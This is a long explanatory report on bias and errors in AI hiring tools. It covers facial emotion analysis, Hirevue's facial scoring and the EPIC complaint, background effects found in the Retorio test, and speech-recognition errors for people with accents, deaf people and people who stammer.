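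Errors in reading emotions may also affect some groups more than others. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) tested two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on 400 official portraits of professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season. She chose these portraits because the players were similar in age, clothing and fitness, and all looked at the camera.

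Rhue reported in The Conversation that, on average, Face++ rated Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service rated them as three times as contemptuous. Face++ gave two players almost the same smile score, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. But it rated the white player's expression as 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry, and the Black player's as 39.2% happy and 27% angry.

Face++ gave Black players higher anger scores than white players however much they smiled. Microsoft's service gave Black players higher contempt scores when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as their smiles widened. A Black applicant could therefore have had to smile more than a white applicant to get the same result.

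Rhue had no record of how the players felt, so she could not count errors directly. Her comparison of similar smiles also relied on the software's own smile scores. But real differences in mood are unlikely to explain such large gaps in official team portraits, and they would not explain why the two services found different negative emotions. The results apply to the 2018 versions of two services, which the study did not test on job interviews.

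### Recent tests in interviews

Jaworski, Makowski and Pondel (2026) describe a prototype that is closer to current hiring software. Two of the three researchers work for Shen.AI, whose technology measures signals from the face. The team recorded 75 people in conditions designed to resemble a job interview and compared the software's output with one expert's judgement.

| What the software assessed | Agreement with the expert |
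| --- | --- |
| Emotion | 85% |
| Stress | 80% |
| Responsiveness to the interviewer | 60% |
| Nonverbal behaviour, from very brief expressions | 55% |

The results for emotion and stress look good, but they measure how often the software agreed with the expert, not whether it detected what candidates felt. If both read a scowl as anger, they would agree even when the candidate was concentrating. These percentages also need a comparison with chance. If most candidates seemed calm, software that labelled everyone calm would often agree with the expert. The low figure for brief expressions is less surprising, given how poorly the video picked up small movements.

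Jaworski and colleagues are more careful than many vendors have been. They say their results do not show that the software can improve hiring decisions, and that it should not be used to infer stable personality traits from a face. A fully representative test would have required real applicants, but the project stopped exploring recruitment because of legal and ethical objections. The EU's AI Act now bans most emotion recognition in the workplace, which makes such a test even harder.

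The results of Zhang and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that the video image carries some information about raters' impressions of a candidate, though less than the candidate's words do. Neither study shows that those impressions were correct.

### Hirevue's use of facial analysis

Hirevue is the best-documented case of an employer's supplier using facial analysis and then giving it up. Mondragon said that the company got about 25,000 data points from 15 minutes of video per candidate, using text, sound and image together. Software could exceed that number by measuring just one action unit in every frame, since a 15-minute video at 30 frames a second has 27,000 frames. The number of measurements also does not show whether any of them helped to identify good employees.

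On 6 November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Hirevue. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) accused the company of unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC enforces the US law against such practices.

The charge of deception concerned the term "facial recognition". Hirevue told candidates that it did not use facial recognition or track their features to identify them. EPIC replied that the FTC's definition includes software that analyses a face to predict expression or emotion. Hirevue's statement was defensible if it referred only to identifying people, but a candidate could easily have taken it to mean that the software did not analyse her face at all.

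EPIC also made a broader charge of unfairness, arguing that candidates could not see their scores, learn how the software produced them or challenge the result, and that Hirevue had not shown its assessments were accurate or unbiased. It wanted the FTC to stop the scoring and make the algorithms public, according to The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019). Hirevue advertised "world-class bias testing" at the time, and later said it had done nothing illegal.

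EPIC probably overstated how many employers used the scores. Its complaint refers to 700 companies that relied on Hirevue's assessments, but Hirevue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said in 2021 that only about 20% of customers used automated scoring. That would be around 140 companies, which fits The Washington Post's figure of more than 100. Those employers had still used them to assess over a million candidates.

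Hirevue announced on 12 January 2021 that it had removed visual analysis from its new assessments. The company explained in its press release that software had become so much better at analysing language that visual analysis no longer added significant value. According to Lindsey Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist, nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*).

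Public criticism also played a part. In Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), Parker said the feature had added some value for customers but "wasn't worth the concern". The two reasons are related, because a company has little to gain from defending a controversial feature that barely improves its product.

These numbers are harder to reconcile with an earlier one. EPIC's case page, *In re HireVue*, says Hirevue stated that facial expressions made up 10 to 30% of a candidate's score. Both figures can be right, because a feature can change scores a lot without making them more accurate. Suppose a model gives words a weight of 0.8 and facial movement a weight of 0.2, with both on the same standardised scale. A candidate whose facial movement is one standard deviation below average then needs answers a quarter of a standard deviation better to make up for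 it. If facial movement hardly improves predictions, the employer gains almost nothing from that penalty.

The best defence of facial analysis is that some jobs require certain expressions. Zuloaga told SHRM that facial movements correlated with performance in some customer-facing roles, where smiling might be important. This argument doesn't depend on reading emotions, since a shop may want staff to smile at customers whatever they feel. But smiling at a webcam is a different task from smiling at a customer, and the gain of 4% was small even though these were the jobs where it should have been largest.

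Sources disagree about when Hirevue stopped using facial analysis. SHRM gives March 2020 and the press release gives "early in 2020", but Wired, in January 2021, described the software as analysing expressions "until now". Kahn wrote that Hirevue had announced the change the previous year, apparently confusing the announcement with the change itself. Hirevue most likely stopped building facial analysis into new assessments around March 2020 and announced this ten months later.

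Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, also refers to new models when describing the decision, and Parker told SHRM that there were thousands of customised models at different companies. Some employers could therefore have kept using facial analysis in older assessments after March 2020, and none of these accounts gives a date for the last use.

A lawsuit under Illinois biometric law might have clarified what the software collected. Hirevue argued that nine of the ten interviews at issue had collected no visual data, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022). But three applicants dropped their claims in January 2026, two months after a judge refused to dismiss them, Bloomberg Law reported.

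The FTC declined to comment when EPIC filed its complaint against Hirevue, and took no known public action against the company. EPIC's case page lists no decision, and an April 2021 EPIC update that mentioned the complaint reported no outcome. Hirevue thus gave up facial analysis without any regulator ruling on whether it was lawful.

Hirevue released an outside audit on the same day as its announcement, which has caused some confusion. The auditors, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". They examined one type of assessment for early-career candidates and told SHRM that this was not a comprehensive audit of the company's algorithms. Their conclusion therefore doesn't show that the facial analysis Hirevue used in earlier years was fair.

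### The comparison with physiognomy

Physiognomy, the practice of judging character from the face, goes back at least to ancient Greece. Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson argue in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that software revives physiognomy when it infers people's character, abilities or future from their appearance or behaviour. They want lawmakers to ban such systems. In *Automated Video Interviewing as the New Phrenology* (2021), the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa compares automated video interviews with phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

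The comparison fits some kinds of software better than others. Smiling is a behaviour, unlike the shape of a jaw, and employers have always paid some attention to how candidates behave. The criticism is strongest for software that infers traits from a still photograph, but the strongest evidence against the criticism also comes from software of that kind.

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues used software to estimate the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) of about 96,000 business school graduates from their LinkedIn photographs. The estimates predicted the rank of the graduates' business school, their pay, their seniority and their career advancement. Their predictive power was comparable to that of race, attractiveness or educational background, and they were only weakly related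 to test scores.

The method builds on work by Kachur and colleagues (2020), who trained software on photographs of more than 12,000 volunteers who had completed a personality questionnaire. The software's estimates had an average correlation of .24 with the questionnaire scores, the same correlation that Liff and colleagues found between Hirevue's interview scores and job performance.

These results suggest that a photograph contains some information about personality or careers, but they do not show that the information comes from the face itself. People choose their profile pictures, and a conscientious person may take more care over lighting, grooming or clothes. The results also do not show that personality explains the link with pay, because a photograph reveals a person's approximate age, sex, ethnicity and attractiveness, all of which can affect how employers treat them.

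Even a much stronger correlation with career success would not settle whether using the software is fair. Suppose employers have for years promoted people with square jaws because they look like leaders. Software trained on career data would correctly predict that square-jawed applicants will be promoted faster. An employer that hired on this basis would repeat the old prejudice, and the next set of career data would seem to confirm the software's predictions.

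I think fairness is also a good reason not to use photographs in hiring, even when they predict something. An applicant rated low in conscientiousness from a photograph can't improve the rating by being conscientious. Employers also use reasoning tests, and people can't easily change their scores on those either, but in a reasoning test applicants do something that resembles part of the job, and a better answer earns a better score. This objection would not rule out using photographs in research on large groups.

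### People whose expressions are atypical

Barrett and colleagues' review gives figures for how often expressions match emotions, but these come mostly from studies of healthy adults. The match may well be worse for people whose faces move differently. Facial paralysis can stop one side of the mouth from rising, and Parkinson's disease can reduce movement across the whole face. Some autistic people show little expression when they are interested, or make expressions that others misread. According to Barrett and colleagues, there is at best weak evidence that people born blind make the expected expressions when they feel an emotion.

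Better detection would not solve this. Software can measure facial movement correctly and still give someone a lower extraversion score because of a disability. An applicant with facial paralysis might give the same answers as Dana in the same voice. With an average lip-corner measurement of 0.60, either applicant would score 4.97, above the cut-off of 4.85. Dana's measurement of 0.36 reduced the score by 0.18 points, to 4.79. If the other applicant's measurement is 0.12, the software subtracts 0.36 points, and the score is 4.61.

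A model could pass every bias check on race and sex while consistently giving lower scores to people with facial paralysis. Hirevue told Wired that it looked for bias by gender, race and age, using information about the people in its training data. Zuloaga acknowledged that it may be harder to know whether something like a stutter affects the scores. Such effects are hard to detect because few applicants have any one condition, each condition affects people differently, and many applicants don't tell the employer about theirs.

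According to the law blog Workforce Bulletin, EPIC's complaint also raised the issue, including how it affects candidates whose eyes move differently from those of sighted people. These candidates can ask for a person to review the video instead, but only if they know that the software analyses their faces. Asking may also mean disclosing a disability to an employer they have never met.

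## The effect of appearance and background on scores

Software that scores a video may respond to the furniture behind the candidate or the light in the room, as well as to her face and behaviour. A model that receives the whole image can use anything in it. Hickman and colleagues' models instead received measurements of words, voice and movement, so a bookshelf could not directly affect the score, though bad light could still make the measurements less accurate.

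### How a bookshelf can change a score

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. During training, a neural network can learn to use any pattern in the grid that helps predict the label, whether it comes from the person or the wallpaper behind them. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example of a model for recognising cows, which may learn to detect grass if nearly all the cows in its training pictures stand on it.

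A model can base its scores on glasses, a headscarf, a hairstyle, a low camera angle or furniture. Suppose 30% of the people in the training videos sit in front of a bookshelf, and raters gave them an average of 5.0 for conscientiousness, compared with 4.6 for everyone else. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the scores of a model that detected only bookshelves would have a correlation of .23 with the ratings. That is almost as high as the .24 that Kachur and colleagues' software achieved with photographs of faces. Testing the model on people from the same sample who were left out of training would not expose the problem, because bookshelves go with higher ratings among them too.

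The link between bookshelves and conscientiousness ratings in the training data may be a coincidence, the books may have impressed the raters, or conscientious people may tend to own more books. But adding a bookshelf to the background doesn't make a person more conscientious, so the score should stay the same when only the shelf changes. Researchers can check this with a counterfactual test, in which they change only one thing in a recording and score it again.

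If the image embeddings in Wang and colleagues' system encode the room as well as the person, a recruiter can't tell whether the room affected the score.

### The test of Retorio's software

In February 2021, journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, published a counterfactual test of software from Retorio, a Munich start-up. The software scored each candidate on the Big Five personality traits. Its developers said it analysed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions.

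The team produced several hundred video clips, according to Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a handbook on investigating algorithms. An actress answered interview questions in different outfits, using the same text and style each time. Video producers also digitally altered recordings of a diverse group of people. Each comparison changed only one factor. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* describes several of the results.

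| Change | Person | Effect on the personality scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glasses | White actress | Less conscientious |
| Headscarf | White actress | Much less neurotic |
| Darker picture | Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| Art or a bookshelf in the background | Asian man | Much more conscientious, significantly less neurotic |

Neither account gives the size of these changes in points. The handbook says only that the results differed considerably in some cases. Each example in the table also describes only one person, so a bookshelf might raise another candidate's score less or not at all.

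The altered recordings are stronger evidence than the separate takes. Even a skilled actress can't repeat an answer with exactly the same pauses and glances, so some of the difference between two takes may come from her performance. When a producer adds a bookshelf to the background of an existing recording, the performance stays the same. The bookshelf's effect on scores also shows that Retorio's description of its software as analysing voice, gestures and expressions was incomplete at best.

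Changing the sound had little effect on the scores. This could mean that the software worked well even with poor microphones, or that the voice affected the scores less than the description implied.

The results are less clear as evidence of discrimination. Employers usually prefer low neuroticism, so the headscarf probably helped the actress. Inverse saw hints of racial bias in the result for the darkened video, but the videos compared differed in lighting, not in the woman's race. To test for a racial difference, the journalists would have needed to darken videos of white people by the same amount and compare the drop in scores.

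The experiment established that the scores were unstable under changes that had nothing to do with personality. It can't show how many real applicants lost a job as a result, because that depends on how employers used the scores and how close each applicant was to the cut-off. Suppose 300 applicants have scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the top 100 advance. If a bookshelf adds 0.1 points, about 23 applicants are close enough to the cut-off that a bookshelf could lift any one of them over it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small effect could change the result for a fair number of applicants, though not for most.

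### Retorio's replies

Retorio told the journalists that such factors count in its assessment "just like in a normal job interview". The company was defending the result as intended behaviour, which is awkward because it sold its software as a way to avoid human bias.

In MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, Retorio's co-founder, Christoph Hohenberger, said he didn't know the details of the journalists' methods. He described Retorio as an assisting tool that people used alongside their own judgement, not "an automatic filter".

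One customer's account supports him. Mark Gray, who used Retorio when hiring for a Danish electronics company, invited most candidates to a Retorio interview regardless of the impression they had made in an earlier call. Those who did well went on to a skills test and a live interview, and he treated the software's evaluation as one piece of information among many. A bookshelf in the video would therefore rarely have decided the outcome. Still, Gray had no way of knowing which candidates' scores were affected by the furniture behind them, so he couldn't have corrected for it.

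### A demonstration with a photograph

Computer science undergraduates at Cambridge worked with two researchers at the university, Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth, to build *Personality Machine*, a free online tool that lets people see the same problem without running several hundred clips through commercial software. The tool gives Big Five scores for a photograph of the user's face. The user can then put on glasses, change the lighting or apply a filter, and watch the scores change. The tool also shows which parts of the face affected the scores most. It processes the picture on the user's computer and deletes it when the user closes the tab.

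Euan Ong, one of the students, said in the University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue* that such models often pick up chance links between personality and unrelated properties of an image, such as its brightness. He called the tool "a toy version" of the models the team believed companies were using. The tool illustrates how this type of model goes wrong, but it is not evidence about any particular product. A commercial system trained on far more varied videos might give more consistent scores, and one that also scores words would depend less on the picture.

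### Whether software can ignore race and gender

Vendors have often claimed that their software is fair because it does not consider race or gender. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) examined how vendors advertised this idea by searching the websites and white papers of Retorio, myInterview and Hirevue for passages on bias, diversity, race and gender. Retorio described its models as "blind to age, gender, or skin color". The company said it compared the average personality scores of different groups and would adjust its data if it found significant differences.

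Drage and Mackereth reply that developers cannot remove race and gender to leave pure personality behind, because they are not separate pieces of information. How people learn to speak, gesture and present themselves depends partly on how others treat them. Observers also have expectations about race and gender, so the same manner may look confident in one person and aggressive in another. A model trained on observers' judgements, or on the people a company has already hired, learns those expectations too. Amazon's experimental recruitment software had a simple form of this problem. It learned to penalise women based on indirect signs of gender in their CVs, and the company abandoned the project.

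The researchers studied marketing and did not test the software, so their argument shows that "blind" software can still be unfair, but not that Retorio's scores were unfair to any group. They acknowledge that the Bavarian test did not prove bias against ethnic minorities, and that AI tools may help some employers hire a more diverse workforce.

A vendor could reasonably argue that it needs no theory of race, only evidence that its scores work equally well for everyone. Retorio's comparison of averages doesn't provide that evidence, because two groups can have the same average score even if the software marks down everyone who sits in a dark room, as long as both groups contain similar proportions of such people. Drage and Mackereth want employers to make vendors disclose exactly where they use AI and how it evaluates candidates, which would at least tell a buyer whether the model receives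 the whole image.

### Tests on newer models

Retorio's software dates from 2021, and many newer products use general-purpose models that take in both text and images. The closest recent equivalent of the Bavarian test is *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine leading models on four tasks, including choosing between job candidates. The researchers started with 100 computer-generated pictures of people and edited features such as the background, lighting and framing while keeping each person recognisably the same. The models then chose between pairs of pictures.

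Across the tasks, the edits significantly changed which picture the models chose. Making the backgrounds and other surroundings more alike before the models chose reduced the effect but did not remove it. Blurring every background would therefore be a sensible step for an employer, but it does nothing about glasses or a dark picture.

Cherep and colleagues looked for edits that would win, using another model's feedback to improve them round by round. The experiment therefore shows how far presentation can sway a model when someone is trying to do so. Ordinary differences between candidates' rooms may matter less. The models were also given only a picture, whereas interview software usually has the candidate's answers as well.

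A model could avoid the problem by declining to judge people from their appearance. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested this with 1,505 photographs of real faces and questions about hiring, law and healthcare. For some questions, such as whether the person is a nurse or a doctor, the correct answer was "Cannot tell". Llama-3.2-Vision gave a different answer 99% of the time, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5.2 and 5.4% for Ovis2.5, which is much smaller than the best-known models. Newer models do not always decline by default, but the results show that a model can be trained to do so.

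Llama's rate of guessing on these questions differed by only 0.7 percentage points between demographic groups, so the model might have passed a test that looked only for unequal treatment.

How a developer asks the question also matters. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) includes a prompt telling the model to estimate a person's salary from a photograph by choosing one of six pay bands, with no option to decline. A model is in much the same position when interview software must give every candidate a numerical score.

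Anyone repeating the Bavarian test today would first have to measure how much scores vary when nothing changes. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International gave identical scripted answers in 16 video interviews with Talenteria's AI interviewer in early 2026. The scores for one role ranged from 4.9 to 6.0, so with a cut-off of 5.5, the same answers would have passed in some sessions and failed in others. The test did not isolate the effect of the picture, and small differences in delivery may have contributed to the variation. Even so, if a bookshelf had appeared in one of those sessions, a half-point change would have been little evidence that it affected the score.

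Talenteria (2026) replied that it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5 and updated its interview software, so the results might not reflect the current product. On CVs, it pointed out that qualified people may weigh the same application differently.

### What appearance can stand in for

Software can treat people differently because of their religion without identifying it. If headscarves affect its scores, most of the people affected will be Muslim women. Hairstyles can similarly stand in for ethnicity, as can brightness if a camera exposes darker skin poorly. Glasses are connected with eyesight and age. A candidate whose condition makes bright light painful may record in a dim room, and the dim lighting may then affect their score.

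Income also affects how candidates appear on video. A candidate with a study, a good webcam and a window facing the desk can produce a better picture than one who shares a bedroom and records on an old phone. This can affect scores even if the developer did not intend it and collected no data on income.

Some of these cues are easier to change than others. Marius Guenzel, whose study estimated personality from LinkedIn photographs, urges particular care with traits that people can't easily change, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?*. A bookshelf background is easy to add, since anyone can download a picture of one, but candidates have to know that it matters, and those who have had coaching are more likely to know. A woman who wears a headscarf for religious reasons can't reasonably take it off to see whether her score improves.

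### The comparison with human interviewers

Retorio's comparison of its software with a normal interview has some merit, because appearance sways people too. Cherep and colleagues found that their edited pictures also changed human choices in online experiments with 154 people. Basch, Roulin and colleagues (2024) warn in *How different backgrounds in video interviews can bias evaluations of applicants* that recorded interviews may add a source of bias by showing evaluators the applicant's home. An employer that replaces the software with recruiters watching the same videos will not get rid of the bookshelf effect.

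However, people and software make this mistake in different ways. Recruiters differ in their tastes, so a candidate who puts one off may appeal to another, but a model applies the same bias at every employer that uses it. A recruiter can also see that a video is dark because the room is poorly lit, and ask the candidate to turn on a lamp.

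## Errors in transcribing and judging speech

Hirevue now scores recorded interviews only on the transcript, so the furniture behind a candidate should no longer affect her score, but her accent still can. Automatic speech recognition produces the transcript, and it makes more mistakes with some people's speech than with others'. Products that also score the voice may treat a long pause as a sign of character. Even when the transcript is perfect, the model that scores it may favour one dialect over another.

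### Word error rate

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) explains that a speech recogniser identifies the speaker's sounds from the audio and uses patterns from its training data to predict the most probable words. Prediction helps when a word is unclear, but it can replace an unusual word with a more common one. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) gives the example of a recogniser that transcribed "Callier center" as "Calgary center".

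The usual measure of such mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words dropped + words inserted) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a candidate says the ten words "I led a small team of nurses on night shifts", and the recogniser transcribes them as "I let a team of nurses on the night shifts". It has substituted "let" for "led", dropped "small" and inserted "the". Three errors in ten words give an error rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts many extra words, as *Effect of simulated hearing loss on automatic speech recognition* points out.

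The measure counts every error equally. Losing "small" does little harm, but writing "let" instead of "led" removes the only evidence that the candidate has led a team. In one of Toyin and colleagues' examples, a recogniser wrote "20" instead of "twenty" in a three-word phrase and got an error rate of 33%, although the meaning was the same. Two candidates with the same error rate can therefore have transcripts of very different quality.

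### How errors lower a score

Suppose four candidates give the same good answer about teamwork. The answer contains 20 words that the scoring model associates with high ratings, such as "helped" and "shared". The model starts at 2.5 and adds 0.1 for each one it finds, so a perfect transcript would earn 4.5. If all transcription errors are substitutions or omissions, and they affect these words as often as any others, the average results are as follows.

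| Word error rate | Key words left | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 | 4.4 |
| 15% | 17 | 4.2 |
| 25% | 15 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 10 | 3.5 |

With a cut-off of 4.3, only the first candidate passes. The numbers are invented, and real models respond less regularly. A model that uses embeddings may recover some of the meaning from the surrounding words. A model that counts two-word phrases loses more, because both words have to be transcribed correctly. If errors occur independently, 90% of such phrases are transcribed correctly at an error rate of 5%, and only 72% at a rate of 15%.

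Hirevue does not score transcripts that it estimates to be less than 70% accurate. The candidate with a 50% error rate should therefore go to a recruiter for manual review. The candidate with a 25% error rate gets a score of 4.0, and the recruiter may never learn that the transcript was at fault. A moderately bad transcript can thus hurt a candidate more than a very bad one. This safeguard also depends on the software's estimate of accuracy, which may be too high when the transcript is wrong but reads as fluent English.

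### Accents and dialects

The best-known study of unequal recognition, *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020), tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when the speakers used identical phrases, which suggests that the systems had trouble with pronunciation rather than grammar or vocabulary.

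According to *A linguistic evaluation*, the error rate of leading speech recognition systems has fallen from 20–30% in 2005 to about 2% today for people reading aloud and 5–12% for spontaneous speech. Interview answers are closer to spontaneous speech, so an employer should give little weight to a vendor's claim of a 2% error rate.

*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison of accents. The researchers, who work for the speech technology company AppTek, recorded 156 people playing agents and customers in unscripted calls and tested 12 publicly available recognisers from other developers. The table gives the average for all 12 and the result for the one with the lowest error rate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B.

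| Variety of English | Average of 12 systems | Best system overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Southern American | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| African American | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| British | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Chinese | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% |

The gap between African American and general American speakers is three percentage points here, much smaller than the 16 points between Black and white speakers in 2020. But the recordings are different, and only ten people spoke the African American variety, nine of them women. The best system makes fewer errors for everyone, but it still makes about twice as many for Singaporean as for general American speakers. In the invented scoring formula, that gap would lower a Singaporean candidate's score by 0.12 points, compared with 0.15 on the average system.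 The reduction would matter only to candidates near the cut-off.

A software update can also make a recogniser more accurate for one group and less accurate for another. Between the second and third large versions of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, the error rate fell from 33.0% to 11.9% for Indian English but rose from 16.2% to 19.1% for South African English. Accuracy also depends on how a vendor divides long recordings. Beck and colleagues found that Whisper's third version had an average error rate of 10.7% when people divided the recordings into short segments, but 42.9% when software cut them every 30 seconds. A recogniser's good published results are therefore weak evidence that a hiring product using it is accurate, unless the vendor has tested the whole product.

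Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, examined whether the gap in error rates between accents shrinks as new speech recognisers come out. They ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, many by people who speak English as a second language. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent with the highest average error rate. The gap averaged between 9 and 26 percentage points, depending on the set, and shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight. In one of those two, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap had started to widen again in the latest releases.

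These gaps are larger than in the call-centre test partly because Metzger and colleagues chose the worst-served accent each time. The biggest setback they found, a rise of 65 points for speakers whose first language is Nkore, came from a Meta system designed to cover many languages rather than to be the best at English, so a sensible vendor would not have switched to it. Still, the researchers argue convincingly that a new system can get worse for a minority accent without its developer noticing, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations that developers reported for these recognisers on English took any account of accents.

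Kevin Parker, then chief executive of the vendor Hirevue, said the company had worked hard to ensure its technology would not discriminate by regional accent, according to Fortune (2021). For *Algorithm-Facilitated Discrimination* (2025), Natalie Sheard, a law researcher at the University of Melbourne, interviewed 23 people about how Australian employers use AI in hiring. One vendor reported a word error rate below 10% for native English speakers in the US and 12 to 22% for non-native speakers, with the highest rate for people from China.

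Sheard's interviewees also worried that software would give low ratings to people with accents or speech disabilities because it had transcribed them badly. Her study shows that people in the industry recognise this risk, and she explains how it could lead to discrimination under Australian law. She did not compare candidates' transcripts with their scores, so her study does not show how many people have missed out on a job because of transcription errors.

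Which words a speech recogniser gets wrong may matter as much as how many. *Beyond Time Saved* describes an evaluation of four recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients in US home care. All four did worse for Black patients than for white ones, and the largest differences were in emotional and social language. An automated score for empathy or teamwork would presumably depend on that kind of language.

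### Deaf speakers and people who stammer

Error rates vary especially widely among deaf speakers. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), 20 deaf and hard of hearing people spoke commands to Amazon's Alexa. Alexa made no recognition errors for half of them. It recognized nothing that two of them said, and its error rate for the other eight ranged from 0.6% to 31%. One participant was shocked that it recognized every command. Another had worked with hearing colleagues who understood their speech, but Alexa did not recognize it.

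The average for these 20 people must lie between 12 and 21%, so it would describe most of them poorly. Interviews are also likely to be harder than this test, because Alexa's commands are short and predictable, and participants could repeat them. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) attributes such errors to the training data, which consists mostly of fluent speech by people without disabilities, whereas deaf people's speech can differ in rhythm, articulation and intonation.

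*J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025) compared Whisper's output for 2,621 podcast clips with transcripts made by the two researchers, who both stammer. Whisper's third version had an error rate of 23% on fluent clips and 42% on stammered ones, even when the correct transcripts left out repetitions. The clips last only three seconds, which gives Whisper little context and makes both error rates higher than they would be in an interview.

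Whisper also invented text. The second version did this in 14% of the stammered clips, for example by adding "God, I'm sorry" after a speaker said "hey". The third version did it in 2.9%, compared with 0.9% of fluent clips. When one speaker repeated the first sound of "earth", it wrote a string of "oink". A recruiter reading the transcript would spot that, but a scoring model might just give the answer a low score.

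Toyin and colleagues got better results on recordings of interviews with people who stammer. They compared the transcripts from 11 recognisers with what the speakers meant to say, leaving out repetitions. NVIDIA's Canary had the lowest error rate, 13.9%, and Whisper's was 16.1%. The recogniser that was best at writing down every repetition had an error rate of 27.4% on the same measure. An interview vendor that scores content should choose a recogniser that removes repetitions, because otherwise the scoring model may count "I I I" as part of the answer.

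Fluent speakers also restart words. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) tested a recogniser on 13 speakers, and it got only 30 to 56% of broken-off and repeated words right. However, the recogniser made about an average number of errors overall for the speaker who hesitated most, so a recruiter can't tell from hesitations alone whether a transcript is reliable.

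### Scoring pauses, pitch and dialect

Products that score the voice directly can penalise the same candidates again. In Hickman and colleagues' models, a faster speaking rate raised the predicted extraversion score. Suppose another candidate gives the same answer as Dana with the same expressions, but a stammer slows her speech to 1.5 loudness peaks per second, two standard deviations below average. With a weight of 0.25, this takes 0.50 points off her score, whereas Dana's faster speech added 0.25. The candidate who stammers would score 4.04 to Dana's 4.79, even with a perfect transcript.

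A model that uses average pitch is partly measuring sex, because women's voices are higher than men's on average. Developers can reduce this effect by measuring how much each person's pitch varies around their own average. But a deaf speaker or someone whose first language has different intonation may still get an unusual result that has nothing to do with the job.

Dialect can affect the score even if the software analyses only the words. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. One of the models was RoBERTa, which Hirevue has used to score transcripts. Hirevue trained its version further on human ratings of interview answers,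 so the result may not apply to it, but the company has good reason to check.

### A high score for the wrong language

Poor speech recognition does not always lead to a low score. In 2021, MIT Technology Review set up a fake vacancy for an office administrator on two products, Curious Thing and myInterview. Its reporter Hilke Schellmann took Curious Thing's telephone interview in English and scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then answered the same questions by reading out the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics. Curious Thing gave her 6 out of 9 for English, and the same again when she repeated the test.

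Schellmann read the same entry to myInterview, which analysed recorded video. It rated her a 73% match for the job, in the top half of the test applicants. Its transcript turned the German into meaningless English, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up". Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with myInterview, said the software had inferred her personality from her voice, not the content of her answers.

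That explanation makes the match score harder to defend. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, replied that intonation is not a reliable sign of personality and that employers can't use it in hiring. Han Xu, co-founder of Curious Thing, said nobody had tested his company's system in German before and called the result extremely valuable for its research.

Neither product detected that the answers were in the wrong language. An employer would have had to read the transcript or listen to the recording to find out, and the scores gave little reason to check. The test does not show that either product was unfair to people with accents. It involved one person and two products as they were in 2021, and few real candidates would answer an English interview in German.

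### The complaint by D.K.

The most detailed public account of a deaf person's experience with these interviews is *Complaint of Discrimination*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US campaign group. The ACLU accuses Hirevue and the financial software company Intuit of discriminating against D.K., an Intuit employee. D.K. is a deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. No agency or court has publicly ruled on the allegations.

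D.K. began seasonal work at Intuit in late 2019, helping customers who used its TurboTax software. According to the complaint, she got good customer ratings and yearly bonuses but scored poorly on one measure, for which software checked how closely she followed a script. The software had misrecognised her words and wrongly reported that she had departed from the script. Intuit moved her from calls to text chat instead of correcting the measure. It later promoted her to a role supporting a team of about 400 people.

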